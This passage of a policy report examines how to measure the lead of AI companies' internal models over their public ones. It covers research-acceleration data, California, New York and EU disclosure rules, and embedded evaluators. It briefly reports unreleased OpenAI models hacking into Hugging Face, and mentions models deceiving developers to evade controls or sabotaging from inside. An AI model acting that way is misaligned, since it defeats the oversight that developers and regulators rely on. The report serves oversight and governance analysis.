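OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures of this kind. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the median member of its research organisation, ranked by usage, was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day at the prices customers pay. The figure at the 90th percentile was over $7,000. The agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, although until June their total running time had been lower than the staff's working time. Running time is a poor guide to output, because an agent can run for eight hours without making progress.

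OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on 18 November, with estimates of how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out the main results. "Human time" is an estimate of how long a person would need for the task.

| Human time | Finished without human help, March | Finished without human help, October |
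|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Four to eight hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

The averages hide wide differences. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. By then, the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

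Doubling the success rate in seven months is a big change, and real tasks are better evidence than a benchmark that may be too easy. But researchers learn which tasks an agent can handle, and if they stopped delegating hopeless ones, the rate would rise with no improvement in the model. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. In the six months before that report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

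More importantly for the gap, the percentages don't separate internal models from public ones. If OpenAI's researchers mainly used GPT-6 Astra in October, when it was already on sale, a customer with the same tools and budget might have got similar results, and the gap could have been close to zero even though the success rate doubled. If they used an unreleased model, part of the improvement reflects the gap, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

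The September report also shows why total computing power can mislead. On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities led OpenAI to restrict where its staff could run the model. Over the next week, the computing power used by Astra-class models in one set of training workloads fell by 59.2 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so the total barely changed. A breakdown by model would have shown, as the total did not, that OpenAI's researchers had sharply reduced their use of their best model in that work.

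Counts of code are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher can get done, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer than necessary.

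### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR instead estimated how fast the models themselves were improving. Its November estimate was that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, Brinsa notes, so it relied on the company's own test results.

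The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming more saturated, which adds to the uncertainty.

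METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the jump in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the unreleased internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend. He says they raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but the lower number comes from an earlier Anthropic document, so newer data may account for some of the increase.

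Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's findings. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR was free to say when it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, saying it did not want to help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year. That may be the most important finding for anyone worried about a runaway lead, and the public has to trust METR's judgement on it.

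The unpublished evidence isn't necessarily more alarming than the published evidence. METR writes that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides remained very unsure how to put it together. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. That left out one of the signs that would have been easiest to compare across companies.

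### Which signs are informative together?

None of these figures measures the gap. METR's estimate compares Anthropic's models with earlier Anthropic models, and OpenAI's success rates cover the work agents do for its staff. A company that automated nearly all of its research and doubled its pace would still have no gap if it released every model on the day staff began using it. Another company could have a large gap without any sign of research automation if it kept a very capable model to itself and used it only for trading stocks.

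A faster pace does, however, widen the gap if the wait for release stays the same. If Anthropic doubled its pace but halved the wait, the gap in points would not change. So an estimate of the pace can help outsiders estimate the gap once the company publishes the dates on which staff and customers got each level of capability. METR already worked with internal dates and scores, and a fuller version of that record would give outsiders much of what they need.

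Chan and colleagues recommend using their metrics together because each has different weaknesses. They would be especially concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated research. Other combinations are more directly relevant to the gap and to who benefits from it.

| Signs that appear together | What they would suggest | What else could cause them |
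|---|---|---|
| Internal scores rise faster, but public releases bring no larger improvements | The gap in capability is growing | The company has tuned its internal models to the tests |
| Test scores barely change when staff get a new model, but they delegate far more work to it | The tests are too easy, or the model underperforms on them | Better tools or a bigger computing allowance |
| Computing power moves from customers to research, and customers' usage limits get tighter | The company is keeping more capability for itself | A temporary shortage of chips |
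| Headcount falls and capital share rises, while research output keeps growing | Control of the research is passing to fewer people | Outsourcing, or more expensive chips |

OpenAI's launch of Astra looked something like the second row, with a flat score on a general index and a reported jump in productivity. Records of what staff delegated in the weeks before and after they got Astra could help explain the mismatch. The company would need to keep tools and budgets constant over that period, or at least report when they changed.

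The most useful addition would be for OpenAI to rerun a sample of October's two-to-four-hour research tasks through an ordinary customer account, with the public filters, a customer's budget and no private tools. The staff's advantage on this kind of work would be small if the public agents finished 44 per cent of the tasks, but large if they finished 20 per cent, even if the two models had almost the same score on a general index. Repeating the test on the public model with the staff's tools and budget would then show how much of the difference came from the model itself.

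## What do disclosure rules already reveal about internal models?

Disclosure laws give the public very little information about internal models, and they don't give regulators enough to calculate the gap between internal and public capabilities. California's law is in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's may not cover a model that its developer never sells. Legislators wrote these rules to prevent disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack, but a company can have internal models a year ahead of its public ones without being close to causing such a disaster.

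### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law binds anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties that concern internal use apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

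The computing threshold works well for internal models because it depends on the computing power used to train a model, whether or not the model is for sale. The revenue threshold works badly because it exempts developers that keep their models internal and earn little. A start-up that raised $10 billion from investors, trained the best model in the world and sold nothing would have the largest possible gap between its internal and public capabilities. Without revenue, though, it wouldn't count as a large frontier developer, so it wouldn't have to send the state regular reports on internal use.

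A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

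The framework has to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also cover how the company protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The company must follow its framework. But Delaney and colleagues point out that there is no minimum standard for the framework, and a company can describe its procedures without mentioning any particular internal model.

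Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule without the office's consent if it informs the office in writing. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the summaries. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't get them by filing a request.

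The law doesn't list what a summary must contain. A company could apparently comply without naming the model, giving a test score or stating when staff started using it.

The public gets more detail when a company deploys a model, which under SB 53 means making it available to a third party. The company must then publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. All of this can go in a system card. A restricted release to partners appears to count as deployment, but giving a model to outside testers for evaluation or to the company's own staff doesn't.

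### What stays out of public view

Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlines an August 2025 draft of the California bill that would have required the publication of internal-use assessments. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators later removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

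There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since details of a company's internal safeguards could help someone steal a model. That argument is much weaker for a model's general capability score or the date staff started using the model. The legislature could have kept the safeguard details confidential and made the scores and dates public.

If Model 2 was above the computing threshold, SB 53 required Anthropic to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the model's internal use. The final version of the law did not specifically require the company to tell the public that the model existed. People know about it because Anthropic published a risk report that went beyond the law's minimum. If a company promises such reports in its framework, SB 53 obliges it to keep the promise, but the company can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and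 a justification within 30 days.

Officials can also learn about an internal model from incident reports. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger. The office must ask on its reporting form whether the incident involved internal use. From 2027, it will publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying the companies.

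Few incidents are serious enough to require reporting. Three of the four categories require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

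SB 53 also protects employees who report concerns, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. An employee could use these protections to reveal a dangerous internal model. However, a large gap between internal and public models isn't itself a safety incident, and an engineer who notices one may not be in the protected group.

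### Could the California rules change?

The duties described above are those in the law as Newsom signed it in 2025, and California has since begun to add to them. In the preamble to State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom says he had just signed a law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that Newsom used the order to tell agencies to draft further rules and to revive the idea of a "kill switch", part of a bill he had vetoed in 2024. On 18 November the state announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

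An instruction to draft rules doesn't change what a company has to file in the meantime. *Trust but Verify*, a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November 2026, still called for California to make sure it received enough information on serious incidents and to prepare for recursive self-improvement. The report treats SB 53 as a first step that generates evidence for later policy, and by that standard the law's thin requirements are less of a failure. But the evidence will be of limited use if the summaries omit the facts that later policymakers need.

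Congress could still override the state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would do so for three years. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither proposal had displaced SB 53 by mid-November, when California was planning to build on that law.

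### New York from January 2027

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* became law in December 2025, and the state then amended it to match California's SB 53 more closely. It repeats most of SB 53's definitions and duties, including those on internal use. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies had no duties under it in December 2026.

One amendment to New York's RAISE Act made it worse at catching companies with large gaps between their internal and public models. The law originally defined a large developer by computing power, but the amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A start-up with a powerful model and no sales would therefore escape the internal-use reports in both states.

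In other respects New York's version is stricter. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company that wants to report less often than every three months needs the office's agreement. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million after a first violation. The office may also share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows such sharing only for incident reports and reports from employees.

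New York will also require a large developer to file a statement with its name, addresses and contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50 per cent, so the office could learn less about who controls an AI developer if the developer goes public.

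The public list will show which companies have filed, but not which models they have or how good those models are. The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model that runs in a Texan data centre for staff in San Francisco might not be covered until the company releases it. As in California, the public has no right to see the internal-use summaries.

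### Does the EU's AI Act cover a model nobody can buy?

The AI Act distinguishes between a general-purpose model, such as Claude, and an AI system, such as Claude connected to a company's code, chips and messaging tools. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, so a purely internal model seems to fall outside them.

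The legal scholar Pistillo argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act can cover internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 paper by Kwon and Casper, draws on his analysis to explain why. Staff rarely use a bare model, because it is much more useful once the company has connected it to its tools, which makes it part of a system. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Under Recital 97, a passage in the Act's introduction, a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

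The research exemptions don't clearly defeat this argument. One covers research and testing before a system goes into service, so it would stop applying once staff rely on the system for real work. Another covers systems built and used solely for scientific research, which on Pistillo's reading would exclude a system that helps develop a commercial product.

There are good reasons to doubt the argument. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but don't create obligations by themselves. Recital 97 also makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that a research assistant fits this exception because customers can use the existing product without it. A regulator could reply that the company couldn't have built its next product without the assistant. The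 regulator's argument looks stronger for a model that writes most of a company's training code than for one that a few researchers are trying out. Kwon and Casper note, however, that the key boundaries remain untested. The argument also concerns use within the EU, so it is open to dispute when all the users are in California.

### How European regulators could learn about internal use

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the Act. It binds only companies that sign it, although others must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. According to Delaney and colleagues, its definition of "use" includes a signatory's own use of its models. Signatories must consider whether a model's ability to automate AI research could create a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. They must also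 protect models against theft or sabotage by insiders, including the models themselves.

A signatory must describe to the European AI Office how it has used a model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. An honest answer could show that a company's internal model helped to build its successor. This requirement comes closer to the concern behind the indicator than anything in the American laws.

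But the description belongs in a detailed Model Report, which isn't due until a company places the model on the market. For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level account of its procedures. Regulators would then learn how a model had contributed to AI research only after its exclusive period had ended, and might never learn this about a model like Model 2.

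The dispute over Recital 97 therefore affects when companies must report. If internal use alone can count as placing a model on the market, a company might owe the detailed report months before customers get the model. Otherwise, companies need not answer the Code's most relevant question while their internal models are ahead of their public ones.

### Where internal models slip through

Kwon and Casper identify three structural gaps in these rules. They trace the gaps to an assumption that a company finishes a product before selling it and that the risks begin with the sale. This assumption suits most products, but an internal model can do valuable work while its developer is still changing it, and it may never go on sale.

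One gap is unclear scope, since neither American state defines what it means to use a model "extensively" inside a company. Suppose Alder gives a new model to 40 researchers for two months and then to 3,000 engineers. It could argue that extensive use began only in the third month, and that its framework required no review before then. Kwon and Casper point to a clearer example in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to cooperate with government evaluations, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody, so it would have little effect on a company that never releases the model.

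Another gap comes from assessing a changing system at fixed points. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January. In February it trains the system further every day, connects it to new tools and gives it more of the company's work. By March the system may be able to do far more than in January, although no single change seemed large enough to report. The EU's Code deals with this better than the state laws, because a company may have to update its report when the system gets access to more tools or computing power. But the company still judges whether the change is material.

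The third gap is that regulators must already have some information to know what else to ask for. Officials will learn from New York's register that Alder exists, but not that it has three unreleased models, so they may not know to ask about the strongest one. The proposed federal bill would let officials demand code and model weights, which would help only if they already knew which company to ask. State officials will receive summaries but will have no independent way to check them against the underlying test results. By comparison, American drug companies submit trial plans and results before a drug reaches the market, and nuclear plants have government inspectors on site.

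Events since January have partly filled this third gap. Anthropic's risk reports and METR's visits revealed much more about internal models than the state laws require companies to publish. But companies agreed to these disclosures, and one with more to hide could have refused. Companies also kept some control over what was disclosed, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of METR's key evidence.

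### One report for three regimes

Delaney and colleagues propose a single risk report that would satisfy all three regimes. The laws let companies decide most of the contents, and the proposal gives them a detailed template that is not itself legally binding.

The report would argue that a company can safely use its riskiest internal model. It would assess whether the model itself, or an employee misusing it, has the ability to cause harm, any inclination to do so, and an opportunity to do it undetected. It should also present the best counterarguments to its conclusions and explain why it left out any recommended evidence.

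The rule covers any internal system that poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released to the public. The risk could be higher because the system is more capable than the public models, has fewer safeguards, or has gone through a new kind of training that makes its intentions harder to check. The rule would have covered Mythos 5 because it lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Model 2 because it was more capable. It would also cover a helpful-only version of a model already on sale.

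This comes close to a test for whether a gap exists, but it would let Alder report less if it sold a dangerous model with no safeguards, because an equally capable internal model would then be no riskier than its public products. That is the right result for measuring the gap, since the public would have the same abilities as Alder's staff, but the wrong one for preventing catastrophes. Delaney and colleagues partly address this problem by advising companies to submit at least a brief report on any model above SB 53's computing threshold.

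When a system is in scope, the company would check whether it invalidates the previous safety argument. If it does, the company would send an update within 14 days, with a full reassessment for a major change and a narrower one for a smaller change. If nothing important had changed, the company would still report every three months to account for the effect of many small improvements.

The shorter deadline matters because many gaps last only weeks. Suppose Alder files its confidential quarterly summaries on 1 January and 1 April, gives staff a much stronger model on 3 February, and starts selling it on 20 March. Under SB 53, the public transparency report would come out on 20 March, 45 days after staff got the model, but the confidential summary might not arrive until 1 April. The officials in charge of internal risks could learn about the model after Alder's customers did. Under the proposal,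 they would learn about it by 17 February. The six weeks between Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement could also fit between two quarterly summaries.

Much of the recommended evidence would help measure the gap. The template includes scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index or a similar test, the share of the company's real coding tasks that a model can complete, and how much more it helps a would-be attacker than public models do. Delaney and colleagues think many of these measures are most informative when they compare the internal model with publicly available ones. The safety argument would also compare the internal model with what anyone can already use, including competitors' products. So a regulator could see Alder's lead over its own products and over the best product on the market, but not its exclusive lead.

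The number of people with each level of access would go into a confidential annex, because details of a company's security could guide a malicious employee. The public therefore still could not see whether access was narrowing from thousands of employees to a handful, though a head count alone seems unlikely to help a thief.

### Required data and missing data

The three regimes omit most of these figures because they have a different purpose. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from a single incident, but a company could accumulate power over years without any incident. Its definition also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it may not cover a government that quietly gained privileged access to the best models. New York's law has the same exclusion. It also doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as damage, so if a company used a secret model to ruin its competitors,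 their investors' losses would not make it a catastrophe.

The California legislature had broader aims, and its opening findings mention the need to track the frontier of AI research and make the public more aware of what frontier models can do. But none of the law's duties requires a company to report a model's capability on a common scale. A company can truthfully report that an internal model poses little catastrophic risk even if that model is far more capable than anything on sale.

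The table compares the data needed for the indicator with each regime's requirements and with the report that Delaney and colleagues propose.

| Data needed | SB 53, in force | RAISE, from 1 January 2027 | EU Code, for signatories | Proposed single report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of first internal use | Not required | Not required | No specific date; past use in the Model Report | Approximate, from a report due within 14 days |
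| Capability score | No common measure; risk summaries at release | Same as SB 53 | Evaluation results in the Model Report | Yes, on benchmarks such as the ECI |
| Comparison with public models | Not required | Not required | Only to justify lighter reporting for a model that is no riskier | Yes |
| Number of users | Not required | Not required | No specific figure | Yes, in a confidential annex |
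| Purpose | Intended uses at release | Same as SB 53 | Yes, including work on other models | Yes, with the model's permissions |
| Release date | Yes | Yes | Model Report due when the model reaches the market | Not a listed item |
| Who sees the information | Public for releases; state officials for internal use | Same as SB 53 | European AI Office | Regulators, with a shorter public version |

The state laws reliably record when the public gets a model, but none of the regimes requires disclosure of the date staff started using it. Without that date, nobody can calculate how long the gap lasted.

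New York may be able to fix this without another law. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could add two lines to the quarterly summary: the date when staff first used the company's best model, and that model's score beside the best public model's. If a company objected that the size of its lead has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, the office could reply that it can't judge a model's risks without knowing how capable it is and how long people have been using it.

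## What further reporting has been proposed, and who could check it?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wants AI companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, whether or not they have released a model. A company might, for example, report its best results in cybersecurity and software engineering every three months. The public, and not only officials, could then see how good internal models are. Mogensen and Stockton describe the proposal in *Beyond benchmarks*, an article based on Cotra's interview with the 80,000 Hours Podcast.

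Companies usually publish scores when they launch a product, so they choose which model to report on and when. Cotra points to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the leading company gets so far ahead that it can sell products that are only slightly better than its competitors' and keep its real progress secret.

Suppose the fictional company Alder releases a model that scores 158 in April and one that scores 161 in October. Anyone who relies on its launch announcements sees three points of progress in six months and may conclude that Alder is slowing down. But its best internal model scored 162 at the end of March, 168 at the end of June and 177 at the end of September. Quarterly reports of the internal scores would have shown a gain of 15 points, with six in the first three months and nine in the next three.

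Cotra asks for the highest score of the quarter, which is harder to manipulate than the score on the last day. Alder would gain nothing by switching off its best model the night before, though it could still delay testing a new model until the next quarter. A rule requiring a test within two weeks of wide internal use could prevent this. Reports would also have to be more frequent if progress sped up.

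Cotra doesn't want to rely on benchmarks alone, because their tasks are tidier than real work. She would also like to know what share of a company's code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI, since that shows where people have dropped out of the process. She suggests companies run randomised trials of their internal tools too.

### Why not report on release day?

Attaching new reporting duties to releases would have three drawbacks, though it would be convenient because companies already test their models and write system cards then. Staff are already rushing to launch the product at that point, so they would be under pressure to finish the report quickly, even if they did it badly. The report would also come after internal use had begun, as the system card for Claude Mythos Preview did. Finally, a model that was never released would never need a report, which would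 give a company that disliked the paperwork another reason not to release its best model.

Reports could instead be due when internal use begins. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends that developers at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Testing then makes sense, because staff could otherwise spend weeks using a model that nobody had checked for dangers. A public report at that point is harder to justify, because it would move the rush to the start of internal use and could reveal a product to competitors months before launch. Staff may also get new snapshots every few days, and a company can't write a full report on each one.

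Reporting on a fixed schedule avoids most of these problems, but staff may already have replaced the models described in a quarterly report. The report is still a reasonable guide to the current model if progress is gradual, but a poor one after a sudden jump. One solution is to require an extra report whenever an internal model stays far ahead of the public ones for more than about a month.

Quarterly reporting wouldn't have helped much with Mythos Preview. With two weeks allowed for preparation, the report on the first quarter of 2026 would have come out on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced the model. Quarterly reporting would have been more useful in the autumn. OpenAI had the model behind its Navier–Stokes solution by 8 September, so the third-quarter report would have had to include that model's score, and outsiders wouldn't have had to guess its general ability from one piece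 of mathematics.

### What else should companies report?

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list published on the blog Noahpinion, recommends reporting more than scores. It covers the science of AI progress, AI's ability to automate particular research tasks, each company's progress towards automating its research, how the company manages the risks of doing so, and the documents that describe how its models should behave. If companies reported how well both their internal and public models can automate research tasks, outsiders could see the gap in the ability most likely to help a leading company extend its lead.

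In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law requiring frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and use independent evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would publish a report at least every six months and could face civil penalties for false statements. Those penalties would matter for any figure that a company calculates about itself. However, six months is too long to track many gaps, since the public's whole wait for an equivalent of Mythos Preview could have fallen between two reports.

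Stix and colleagues recommend that companies extend their safety policies to internal deployment and test, before staff use a model, whether it might secretly work against its developer. They also suggest that companies tell the government about their internal models in return for access to energy and better security. This would give companies a reason to report without a law requiring it. But it would also give one government early knowledge of the best models, and tracking the gap is supposed to reveal privileged access by governments too. At least the main figures would therefore have to go to someone outside the executive branch.

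Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see transparency as one of several defences against AI-enabled coups. They also want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access to them. A parliament or court could learn from a published score that it had fallen behind a company, but it would need access to comparable AI to catch up.

### Evaluators inside the companies

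Outsiders can't check any of these reports without seeing the models, or at least the records of who used them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access close to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the idea immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

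On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

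*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team had six members and that Anthropic had no veto over their findings. But the company could require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). So METR can publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes, but readers may not see all the reasons for it, as happened with METR's study of the company's research pace.

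By then, Anthropic's competitors had also promised to let outsiders in. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The two-page text, which Trump posted on his social network Truth Social, sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

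1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the others and receives their reports.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

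A company that follows the accord will have much of the data needed to calculate its gap, because it has to monitor its models during training. But the outside auditor assesses the controls, which could work perfectly while the gap grows, and reports to the board, not to the public. Directors may be a useful check on a reckless engineering team, but less so on a chief executive who helped choose them.

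In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) went beyond voluntary promises and made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others were risk assessments, testing and audits, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. Under such a law, New York could ask for figures on the gap even if Congress didn't.

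The schemes offer quite different kinds of information:

| Proposal | What outsiders would learn | When | Who receives it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's scores | Best internal results on key benchmarks | Fixed dates, such as every three months | The public | No checker named |
| Delaney and colleagues' risk report | Why the company considers its riskiest internal model safe, with scores | Within 14 days of an important change, otherwise every three months | Regulators, with a shorter public version | Regulators, using the evidence in the report |
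| Anthropic's June framework | The company's overall level of risk | At least every six months | The public | An independent evaluator |
| White House Accord | Whether safety controls work | No date reported | The company's board | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Whether the company keeps its commitments, and any incidents | Continuously | The evaluators, who publish their findings | The evaluators themselves |

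### Could a company ignore its evaluators?

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent enough, it has too few people, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic gives METR free access and usage, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also names OpenAI and xAI as companies that do so.

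METR's pilot with four companies in early 2026 shows how such ties can affect the work. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. METR also dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and says that its need for good working relationships influenced its decisions. The companies had no right to approve the final report, though they got a week's notice of its contents. METR was unusually open about all this and called for clearer standards.

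The most serious complaint is that a company can end the arrangement. A bank supervisor has legal powers, and a bank can't remove the supervisor for asking unwelcome questions, but Anthropic could withdraw METR's access. Any company would be most tempted to do so when it had the most to hide. An agreement could reduce that temptation by letting evaluators announce immediately that they had lost access, which would warn the public. The pilot's quiet exit option made such a warning impossible. A law like the one Amodei wants could go further and make access compulsory.

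Staffing depends partly on who employs the evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that relies on a new industry of private evaluators. It suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers, but they would need enough staff. Under the framework it reviewed, a developer could release a model if the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation missed its deadline for testing it. If the evaluators stay private, companies might choose the most lenient one. Anthropic's June framework would counter this with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

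The gap is easier to check than most things embedded evaluators have to judge, and much easier than whether a model secretly resists its developer. Evaluators need the internal and public scores, the dates when each model became available, and the access records that show whether staff were using the models. Six people could probably do this at one company.

### Certifying a gap without revealing the model

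An evaluator who certified the size of the gap would reveal the internal model's score even without publishing it, because anyone can test the public model. If the public model scores 162 and the evaluator certifies a gap of 9 points, a competitor can add the two numbers to learn that the internal model scores 171.

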